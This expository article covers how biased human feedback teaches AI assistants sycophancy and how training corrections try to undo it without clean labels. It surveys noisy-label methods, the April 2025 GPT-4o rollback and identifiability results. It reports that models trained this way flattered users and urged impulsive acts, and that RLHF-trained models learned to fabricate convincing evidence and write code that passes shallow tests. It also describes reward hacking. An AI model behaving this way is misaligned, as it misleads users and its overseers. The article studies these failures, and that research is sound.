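# Correcting what an AI model learned from flawed feedback when no clean feedback is available

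## How training feedback goes wrong

Companies train AI assistants partly on feedback. People, or programs standing in for them, judge the assistant's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Some of these judgments are wrong, and many of the errors are biased in the same direction. For instance, raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, so the assistant learns sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or good advice. Often nobody can supply better judgments, because the task is too hard for the available raters or because the raters share the bias. The question is then how far training can still recover the behaviour the developers want, using the flawed judgments and whatever else is available.

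### From ratings to a trained model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text across an enormous collection of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next, they train it with reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy at this stage, writes answers to prompts, the answers are scored, and each update shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring ones. When the scores are based on human judgments, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

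People cannot score every answer while training runs, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. A rater sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

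Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change them. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under the formula.

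The policy then trains against those scores, with a penalty for straying:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy π, and π₀ is the model before this stage of training. The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Developers want the penalty because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer, and its scores mean little for answers very different from those. The exact solution that maximizes this expression is the policy that multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, small differences in reward therefore change these probabilities a lot.

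### Random and systematic error

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: the true reward, which careful experts would give without a time limit; the human reward, which hurried raters give; and the training reward, which stands in for the human reward. Errors can enter in two places. The raters can make mistakes, and the reward model can imitate the raters badly. Making the imitation more accurate fixes only the second kind of error, because an accurate imitation reproduces the raters' mistakes.

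Whether more data helps depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose distracted raters flip one label in four at random. An answer that would otherwise win 80% of its comparisons now wins 65%. The better answer still wins more often than it loses, and a reward model trained on enough comparisons can distinguish 65% from 50% with as much confidence as needed.

Experiments with artificial noise suggest that training can tolerate many random label errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the learning trend from the noiseless runs persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The authors suspect that the noise needs more samples to average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models stayed competitive with their noise-free baseline when a quarter of the labels were random.

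Ordinary slips are common in real data too. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, with the verdicts of eight strong reward models. For about a quarter of the labels, at most three of the eight agreed with the human. One user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the answer that the rater preferred suggested talking to the dog. (The eight judges themselves learned from preference data, so their disagreement with a label is a hint of error and no more.)

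A systematic error depends on features of the prompt or the answer. Suppose raters give flattering answers a bonus b, and let r be how much they actually value an answer. When A is the flattering answer, the reward model fits r(A) − r(B) + b. More comparisons make the estimate of that sum more precise, but they don't show how much of it is b. Ratings alone provably cannot separate what people value from a bias in how they rate.

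*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes errors of this kind, which push in one direction, concentrate on certain prompts and can recur across raters who work under the same conditions. In its example, an answer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 53%, which is a lead of 0.12 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. Policy training can then enlarge the effect. With a β of 0.1, the exact solution above multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^1.2, or about 3.3, so two answers that started out equally likely end up at 77% and 23%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also treats errors that vary with the prompt as typical of preference data, and finds that policy training amplifies them.

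A systematic error can steer the policy only if it favours some kinds of answer over others. The reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* also held steady under a systematic shift in their graded labels.

### Evidence that ratings lean

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the early evidence on sycophancy. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. However, the effects were small, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made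 an answer more likely to be chosen.

The same researchers also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. A persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that also explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access mostly chose the truthful, explained answer, though less reliably as the misconceptions grew harder. The test was harsh because the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score. But policy training also favors whatever scores highest, so a harsh test is arguably the relevant one.

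Agreement is only an error when the user is wrong, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, rebuilt the measurement around that point. An automatic grader, which matched human verdicts about 92% of the time, rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The team then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the less agreeable one from the share in which it was the more agreeable one:

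| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public site) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Most of these results are less alarming than the 2023 account. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was right. The exception is the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims. The bias evidently varies with the subject, the raters and their instructions, so it can't be measured once and subtracted everywhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset in which users are mostly right can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model that agreement is rewarded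 in general.

Harm ratings can contain systematic bias as well as random error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared scores that the same person gave to similar material. In one dataset, PRISM, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale for more than half of these pairs. One annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This variation looks random. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful than the consistent half did, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

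It is less clear which group was right, because a rater who scores everything near 100 is automatically consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering yields a better reward model. They also don't claim that averaging always fails. Averaging recovers the signal when raters understand the question the same way, their views are stable, and the question itself doesn't distort their answers. Many plain comparisons of quality probably meet those conditions.

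Raters may also be unable to check an answer at all. Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train small models of the time to answer questions about long stories and solve programming problems. They paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for a story answer and ten for a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. After training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% for stories and from 30% to 48% for programs. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote faulty code that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

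Chandna, Fluri and Carroll contest these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They went through the code and found that the reward model had scored story answers without access to the story. The policy had been given only a short opening passage, which left about 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. When they reran one of the three settings with a newer model and full texts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking, meaning that the policy scores well in a way its designers did not intend. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues defended the restriction as deliberate, arguing that people short of time cannot read the whole source either. The critics have the better case about ordinary RLHF, and the 2024 figures should not be used as an estimate of it. But the experiment is still relevant to cases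 where neither the raters nor the reward model has access to what makes an answer true. In those cases the reward cannot depend on truth, so the policy can only learn to be persuasive.

The strongest recent evidence comes from people rating answers about themselves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, who either imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online crowd had judged them to be in the wrong or discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat. Each participant received replies that either took their side or did not. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Many described the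 sycophantic model as objective or fair.

The participants reported their satisfaction accurately, but satisfaction was a poor measure of good advice, so ten times as many participants would have produced the same bias.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal was informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that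 something went wrong, but users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. By OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The tests before launch did not catch the sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it, consistent with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it decided to launch based on the positive user signals. The intended behaviour was clear, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed this out to Fortune (2025).

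OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

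OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to April 29, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. By then OpenAI had restored the old model, but it was still testing new fixes. To repair the update properly, OpenAI would have needed to know which signal to reweight and how to measure whether the reweighting had worked. It could roll back without knowing either, though it lost the useful parts of the update. The rollback was possible only because an earlier, more balanced version existed. A model that has been biased since its first round of feedback has no such version to restore.

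### What remains without clean feedback

Clean feedback means labels or ratings that correctly reflect the intended behaviour on the task in question. Without it, developers can't relabel the data, bring in better raters for the same task, or fit a new reward model to corrected comparisons. Less obviously, they also have no set of right answers for choosing between correction methods or deciding when to stop training. Researchers who test a correction method usually keep such a set to score it with, but if they also use it to tune the method's settings, the method has relied on clean feedback.

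Developers still have several things to work with:

- The flawed feedback itself. Most of it points the right way, as the crowdworkers who usually chose the truthful answer show.
- A guess about the flaw. OpenAI's testers had an impression and no measurement, but a developer who suspects flattery, or a taste for long answers, can go and look for it.
- A few trusted labels, or trustworthy labels on easier tasks. People who cannot judge a hard program in ten minutes can often judge a simple one.
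- Several raters. Their disagreements expose the mistakes that they do not share. Shared mistakes stay hidden, and so, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, does the rater who misreads the question in the same way every time.
- The model's own knowledge from pretraining. Sharma and colleagues put a user's request for truthful answers in front of each dialogue that the Claude 2 reward model scored. With no new labels, the same reward model then selected more truthful answers than before, though far fewer than a perfect judge would have.

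## Correcting labels by estimating how often they are wrong

If a developer knows how often raters pick the wrong answer, simple arithmetic can correct for much of the effect of those mistakes. Estimating the error rate is hard, because nobody can check the labels and the rate may differ from one kind of prompt to another.

### The correction formula

Take two answers, A and B, and let p be the rate at which careful raters would choose A. Suppose each recorded choice is the wrong way round with probability e, whichever answer deserved to win. A then collects wins in two ways, from correct records of real wins and from flipped records of real losses:

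observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

If A wins 62% of the recorded comparisons and e is 0.2, the true rate is (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.70.

When e is 0.5, the labels are random and the denominator, 1 − 2e, is zero, so p can't be recovered. When e is close to 0.5, the correction works but needs a lot of data, because dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies the sampling error. Matching the precision of clean labels takes roughly 3 times as many comparisons when e is 0.2 and 25 times as many when e is 0.4.

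Most datasets don't repeat the same pair often enough to compute a rate, so in practice developers correct the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a reward model, the loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), worked out a correction that also covers unequal flip rates. Let a be the chance that a rater records a true win for A as a win for B, and b the chance of the reverse mistake. (The two differ if, say, A is always the answer on the left and hurried raters lean left.) Write L_A for the ordinary loss when the label is "A won" and L_B for the loss when it is "B won". The corrected losses are:

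- for a recorded win for A: [(1 − b)·L_A − a·L_B] / (1 − a − b)
- for a recorded win for B: [(1 − a)·L_B − b·L_A] / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the loss is (0.7·L_A − 0.1·L_B) / 0.6 for a recorded win for A and (0.9·L_B − 0.3·L_A) / 0.6 for a recorded win for B. When A really is better, 90% of the labels are wins for A and 10% are wins for B, so the weighted average of the two losses is exactly L_A. With enough data, the model therefore trains as if the labels were clean. But this holds only on average. The subtracted terms let the loss on a single comparison fall without limit as the model becomes more confident, and a large model with little data can overfit to that.

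Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) adapted the equal-rates version to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, and called the result rDPO. DPO inverts the exact solution from the previous section. If the best policy is the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), then β·log(π/π₀) can stand in for the reward, and the policy can learn from the comparisons directly.

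### Errors that depend on the content

The usual correction applies one value of e to every comparison, and sycophancy doesn't fit that. Suppose that in a tenth of the data the user states a false belief, and that raters flip 70% of the labels on those prompts. A truthful answer that deserves to win 90% of the time then has an observed rate of

0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.34

If raters flip about 14% of the labels on all other prompts, the average over the dataset is 20%. A developer who sets e to 0.2 has the right average, but the correction moves 0.34 further from the truth, to (0.34 − 0.20) / 0.60, or about 0.23. In Bradley-Terry terms, this increases the flattering answer's lead from 0.66 points to 1.19.

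For any e below one half, the correction pushes observed rates away from 50%. This helps when errors have diluted a correct majority, but makes the estimate worse when the majority is wrong. The formula gives the correct rate if e is set to 0.7, the actual error rate for these prompts: (0.34 − 0.70) / (1 − 1.40) = 0.90. However, the developer doesn't know that error rate.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested uniform correction against errors of this kind. They flipped labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, according to a rule based on features such as answer length. Then they trained a small model, Pythia-1B, and measured the share of clean test pairs it ranked correctly. When the rule flipped 10 to 30% of the labels, rDPO beat plain DPO by one to four percentage points. At 40%, correction did worse than no correction, with rDPO scoring 47.67%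 and plain DPO 51.87%.

Their own method, FA-DPO, scored 70.77% on the same data. It estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison and puts the flip formula inside the loss:

loss = −log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

Here p is the model's probability for the recorded choice, and e comes from a small logistic model. In these tests, the logistic model used the answers' lengths, which were closely correlated with the flip rate. With real raters, we wouldn't know in advance which features predict mistakes. The supporting theory is also circular, because it shows that the policy converges on the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the flip rates converge if the policy's preferences are accurate. To get started, Xu and colleagues fit the flip model early in training, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors. That helps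 with scattered mistakes, but a model can be expected to learn "agree with the user" early too, because it is also a general pattern.

### Estimating the error rate without clean labels

The classic way to estimate error rates without an answer key is to compare several raters. Dawid and Skene proposed this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), using the example of five anaesthetists who graded 45 patients' fitness for anaesthesia. The procedure starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates against that guess, recomputes the likely true labels giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that, for items with the same true label, raters err independently of one another.

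When there are two possible labels, the rates at which three raters agree with each other can be used to work out how often each is wrong, without any true labels. Suppose the raters flip 10%, 20% and 30% of their labels. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The first and third agree 66% of the time, and the second and third 62%. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each of these is the product of the two raters' values of 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels a rater flips. The square of the first rater's value is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so that value is 0.8 and the first rater's e is 0.1.

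A square root has two signs, however, and an e of 0.9 fits equally well. The usual way out is to assume that raters do better than chance. On the false-belief prompts that assumption fails. Three raters who each flip 70% of labels there, independently, agree in pairs 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, exactly like three raters who flip 30%. The better-than-chance assumption selects 30%, and the correction turns the observed 0.34 into (0.34 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.10, the mirror image of the true 0.90. Pooling these prompts with the rest doesn't rescue the method, because all the raters then do badly on the same tenth of the data and their errors are no longer independent. If they also make the same mistakes on the same comparisons, they agree more and look more reliable. (The next section shows that this is a limit of the data and not only of this method.)

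Preference datasets with a single label per comparison can't support this kind of estimate. An alternative is to treat bad labels as rare outliers to which a decent model will assign a low probability. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called R3M, which adds a separate correction term δ to each comparison, so that the probability of the recorded choice depends on r(winner) − r(loser) + δ. The loss includes a penalty of λ for every unit of δ, which keeps most of the terms at zero. The best δ has a simple formula, and it limits how much any one label can influence the reward model's training. With λ at 0.8, a label counts as an outlier once the model gives it less than a 20% chance, and its influence stops growing below that point.

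R3M provably finds the true reward, but only if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for instance from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. Raters who always get the same fraction wrong violate that condition, as does any lasting bias. R3M still helped in experiments the theorem doesn't cover. In simulated robot control, Bukharin and colleagues tried raters who overweight the last few moments of a clip, a systematic error, and the trained robots improved in all nine settings, though sometimes by very little. With Llama-2 7B and the unaltered HH-RLHF dialogues, answers from the DPO version of R3M beat those of the starting model 64.13% of the time, compared with 59.88% for plain DPO, as judged by Claude 3. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rates were 62.13% and 57.71%.

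*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) goes further and lets a label's influence approach zero as the model's probability for it falls. Its method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's influence by that probability raised to a power γ. With the default γ of 2, a label to which the model gives a 10% chance keeps about a hundredth of its influence. The method assumes that fewer than half the labels are wrong and that a model fitted to clean data would give the wrong ones very low probabilities.

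Under those assumptions, the share of bad labels can also be estimated. If wrong labels have almost no influence, the model is in effect fitting only the clean part of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by an adjustable factor, and the best-fitting factor should equal the clean share. They tested this on film-review text with randomly flipped labels, using a sentiment classifier to determine the correct ones. The estimate was accurate until the true share of bad labels reached 20%, then levelled off. At a true share of 40%, the default setting gave an estimate of 24%, although 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Setting γ to 6 gave 41% and setting it to 8 gave 44%, but a developer would need to know the true share already to pick the best setting.

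Estimates from real data have the same weakness. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of HH-RLHF is mislabelled, while R3M flags 1.2% of it and 10.8% of the summarization data. These numbers depend on the model used to judge the labels and on how surprising a label must be to count as bad, so none of them should be used as e in a correction formula. The flagged labels are still worth examining. Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels R3M flagged than with the rest, and deleting those flagged by Hölder-DPO improved every training method that Fujisawa and colleagues tried. In many of the deleted comparisons, both answers gave the information sought by a harmful request, so flipping the label may not have made it correct.

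Neither method is likely to help on the false-belief prompts, where 66% of the labels favour the flattering answer. A model that has learned this pattern assigns those labels a high probability, so the honest 34% become the outliers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, return to a single flip rate but try to remove the need to know it. Their two losses, URM for reward models and UDPO for policies, share one form:

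loss = −log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], with a = η / (1 − η)

In this formula, e is the base of natural logarithms, Δ is the score gap in favour of the recorded choice, and η is the assumed flip rate. Apart from a constant, this is the FA-DPO loss with the same flip rate for every comparison. The loss on one comparison can't exceed −log a, which is about 1.39 for a flip rate of 0.2, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect on training.

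Wang and colleagues prove that if all careful raters would choose the same answer, guessing too high a flip rate does no harm as long as the guess stays below one half. When careful raters disagree, a high guess can distort the result. Suppose the true split is 70–30, the labels contain no errors, and the flip rate is set to 0.4. The correction formula gives (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.20 = 1.5, which is impossible as a probability, so training pushes the preference towards certainty. A high guess therefore makes every clear majority look unanimous. That may be fine for picking the better of two answers, but it erases the difference between a slight preference and a strong one. On the false-belief prompts, it makes the flattering answer certain to win. The paper extends its guarantee to errors that vary by prompt, but only if the assumed rate is at least as high as the worst one, which is impossible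 at 70% because the assumed rate must stay below one half.

The tests added random errors to any mistakes the datasets already contained. To test reward models, a language model wrote 20 answers, the reward model chose one, and GPT-5 compared it with the language model's default answer. With Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit summaries and an extra 40% of labels flipped, the chosen answer won 77.5% of the time under URM and 69.1% under the standard loss. Without extra flips, the figures were 82.8% and 79.4%. Across datasets and flip rates, UDPO averaged 85.9% and plain DPO 71.4%, but Dr. DPO, a competing method without a flip-rate correction, averaged 85.3%. The losses need no clean labels in training, but developers still have to tune the flip rate, and tuning it by win rate relies on the judge's ratings.

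### Methods that need some clean labels

Dawid and Skene's procedure, R3M, Hölder-DPO, URM and UDPO can run without clean labels, but they need most labels to be right for each kind of prompt. The remaining two methods can work when most labels are wrong, but both use clean labels to do so.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own reliability. In the Bradley-Terry formula they multiply the score difference by a weight w between 0 and 1. A low w flattens the curve, so the choice reveals little about which answer is better. To set it, they ask a language model how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. If that probability is D, then

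w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the cut-off and k sets how sharply the weight drops. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a D of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.95 and a D of 0.8 gives 0.05. Three biased labels then weigh 0.15 together, and a single honest label outweighs them. D depends on the answer that the rater chose as well as on the question, so a rater who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps full weight.

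In their main test, Horter and colleagues took a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases and made three out of four labels favour the biased answer. Mistral-7B answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before training on these labels. When every comparison had the same weight, the model learned the bias almost perfectly and its accuracy fell to about 1.8%. When each comparison had its own weight, accuracy reached 67.6%, and it reached 53.5% when five out of six labels were biased.

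This success came from the judging model, which added information that the labels lacked. Compared with fixed weights, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time. The researchers used 20 annotated examples per bias, about 580 clean labels in total, to find where the judge was consistently wrong and reverse its verdicts there. They also chose k and θ on a validation set with known answers. A developer with no clean labels could still use the judge, but would not know for which biases to reverse its verdicts. The judge's task was also easier than spotting flattery in an ordinary conversation, because each question in this dataset had a known bias and a clearly biased option.

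Debiased DPO, from Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, makes no assumption about what causes the errors. It starts with many cheap labels from an AI judge and a smaller sample that has both cheap and trusted labels. On that sample, the developer computes the training loss twice, once with each kind of label. The difference estimates what the judge's errors do to the loss, and the method subtracts it from the loss on the cheap data:

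corrected loss = loss(cheap labels, all data) − [loss(cheap labels, sample) − loss(trusted labels, sample)]

If the sample contains different kinds of answers from the rest of the data, the method reweights them to match. For the false-belief prompts, cheap labels in the sample give the truthful answer 0.34 and trusted labels give it 0.90, so the method in effect adds back the missing 0.56, which works even though the majority was wrong.

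Xia and colleagues gave trusted labels to 20% of the comparisons in each test. The table shows how often the trained model's output won. Sampling was close to deterministic in the summary and dialogue tests. The last column shows how much of the win-rate gap between training on untreated labels and training on all-trusted labels was closed by the correction.

| Task and source of errors | Mixed labels, untreated | Debiased DPO | All labels trusted | Gap closed |
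|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 40% random flips | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% | 77% |
| Summaries, 40% random flips | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% | 90% |
| Dialogue, 40% random flips | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% | 92% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% | 60% |

The last row shows the most realistic test, in which a small model supplied the labels to be corrected and a much larger one supplied the trusted labels. The two disagreed on about 38% of comparisons. The error rate was nearly the same in the tests with random errors, yet the correction closed less of the gap here. A weak judge's errors therefore seem harder to remove than random ones, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two dialogue tests used different models and judges.

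It's also unclear how much the cheap labels contributed, because the experiments include no model trained on the trusted 20% alone. When estimating a single rate, adding cheap labels can make the estimate less accurate. With 100 trusted comparisons on the false-belief prompts, the trusted labels alone give the truthful answer's win rate with a standard error of about 0.03. Using the same 100 comparisons to correct the cheap labels raises the standard error to about 0.06, because each flipped label adds noise to the measured difference. For two evenly matched answers, this kind of correction beats using the trusted labels alone only if the cheap labels are wrong less than a quarter of the time. Training a language model is more complicated than estimating one rate, so this result may not carry over. But giving extra weight to the trusted labels in DIPO, a related method by Xia and colleagues,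 raised its win rate on summaries from 71.71% to 77.55%. A developer with a trusted sample should probably try training on it alone before building a correction around it.

The sample also has to be free of the bias being corrected. If the trusted raters favor flattery as much as the cheap judge does, the two sets of labels match, the measured bias is close to zero, and subtracting it leaves the sycophancy in place.

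## Why the feedback alone cannot reveal a shared bias

On the false-belief prompts in the previous section, raters chose the truthful answer 34% of the time. Under the example's assumptions, raters flipped 70% of the labels, but a developer sees only the 34%, and other explanations fit it equally well. The raters may instead have made no mistakes and valued agreement more than truth.

| How often the truthful answer deserves to win | How often raters record the wrong choice | How often the truthful answer wins |
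|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 34% |
| 34% | 0% | 34% |
| 10% | 30% | 34% |

The correction formula produces a row like these for any error rate up to 34% and for any from 66% upwards. More labels don't narrow the choice, because every row predicts an observed rate of exactly 34%. Going from a hundred labels to a million only reduces the standard error of the observed rate from about 5 percentage points to about 0.05. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether even unlimited data could show which of several explanations is true.

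Extra raters help a little. If raters share the same values, frequent disagreement shows that their error rate is above zero. But Dawid and Skene's procedure can't distinguish an error rate of 70% from one of 30% without assuming that raters are right more than half the time, and the model should answer truthfully under one of those rates and flatter under the other.

In a Bradley-Terry model, the flattering answer's 0.66-point lead could reflect a real preference for that answer, or it could be the sum of a real 2.20-point deficit and a 2.86-point bonus for flattery.

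### Values and decision procedures

The same difficulty arises whenever someone tries to work out what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe it in general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns values into actions and contains all the person's mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) equals the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows this policy perfectly, so further observation can't help.

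Even then, any values fit the behaviour, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs the observed policy. For example, the raters might value only long answers, but decide in a way that makes them choose the truthful answer 34% of the time.

That explanation is contrived, and the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to produce the policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

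- The person values nothing, and the planner outputs the observed policy regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these can be written as the policy plus a line or two of code. A sensible pair needs much more, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and where it applies. One of the paper's examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A sensible pair would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as rational where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the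 sensible pair to be more complex than the absurd ones, though they argue for this without proving it.

Their other result doesn't need that conjecture, and it is more worrying for feedback. If you reverse the values in the sensible pair, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it receives, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer, so preferring simpler programs can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. The table above has a small example of this, since replacing 90% and 70% with 10% and 30% leaves the observed rate unchanged.

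These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name, but only if they already knew the correct pair.

Ordinary reward modelling avoids the problem by using the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that raters are noisy but unbiased. The reward model therefore treats whatever people tend to choose as what they value. This is close to the absurd explanation that people value doing exactly what they do, but it is a reasonable approximation where raters mostly get things right.

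People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions, because no one can derive them from observation alone.

Looking at how someone reached a decision may also help. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a very strong hand, and calls. She may want the money and think she will win because of her cards, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. Either way she calls, but an observer who could inspect her reasoning could check whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. The observer would still have to know which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob.

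### Reward signals with unknown faults

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the problem from the perspective of the system being trained. In its model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function may change that number before the agent sees it. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

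"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem about regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If any corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. A policy that earns more true reward in one world therefore earns less in the other. For example, a robot that observes high reward in the shower could distrust that reward and bake cakes instead, but the cake reward might be the faulty one.

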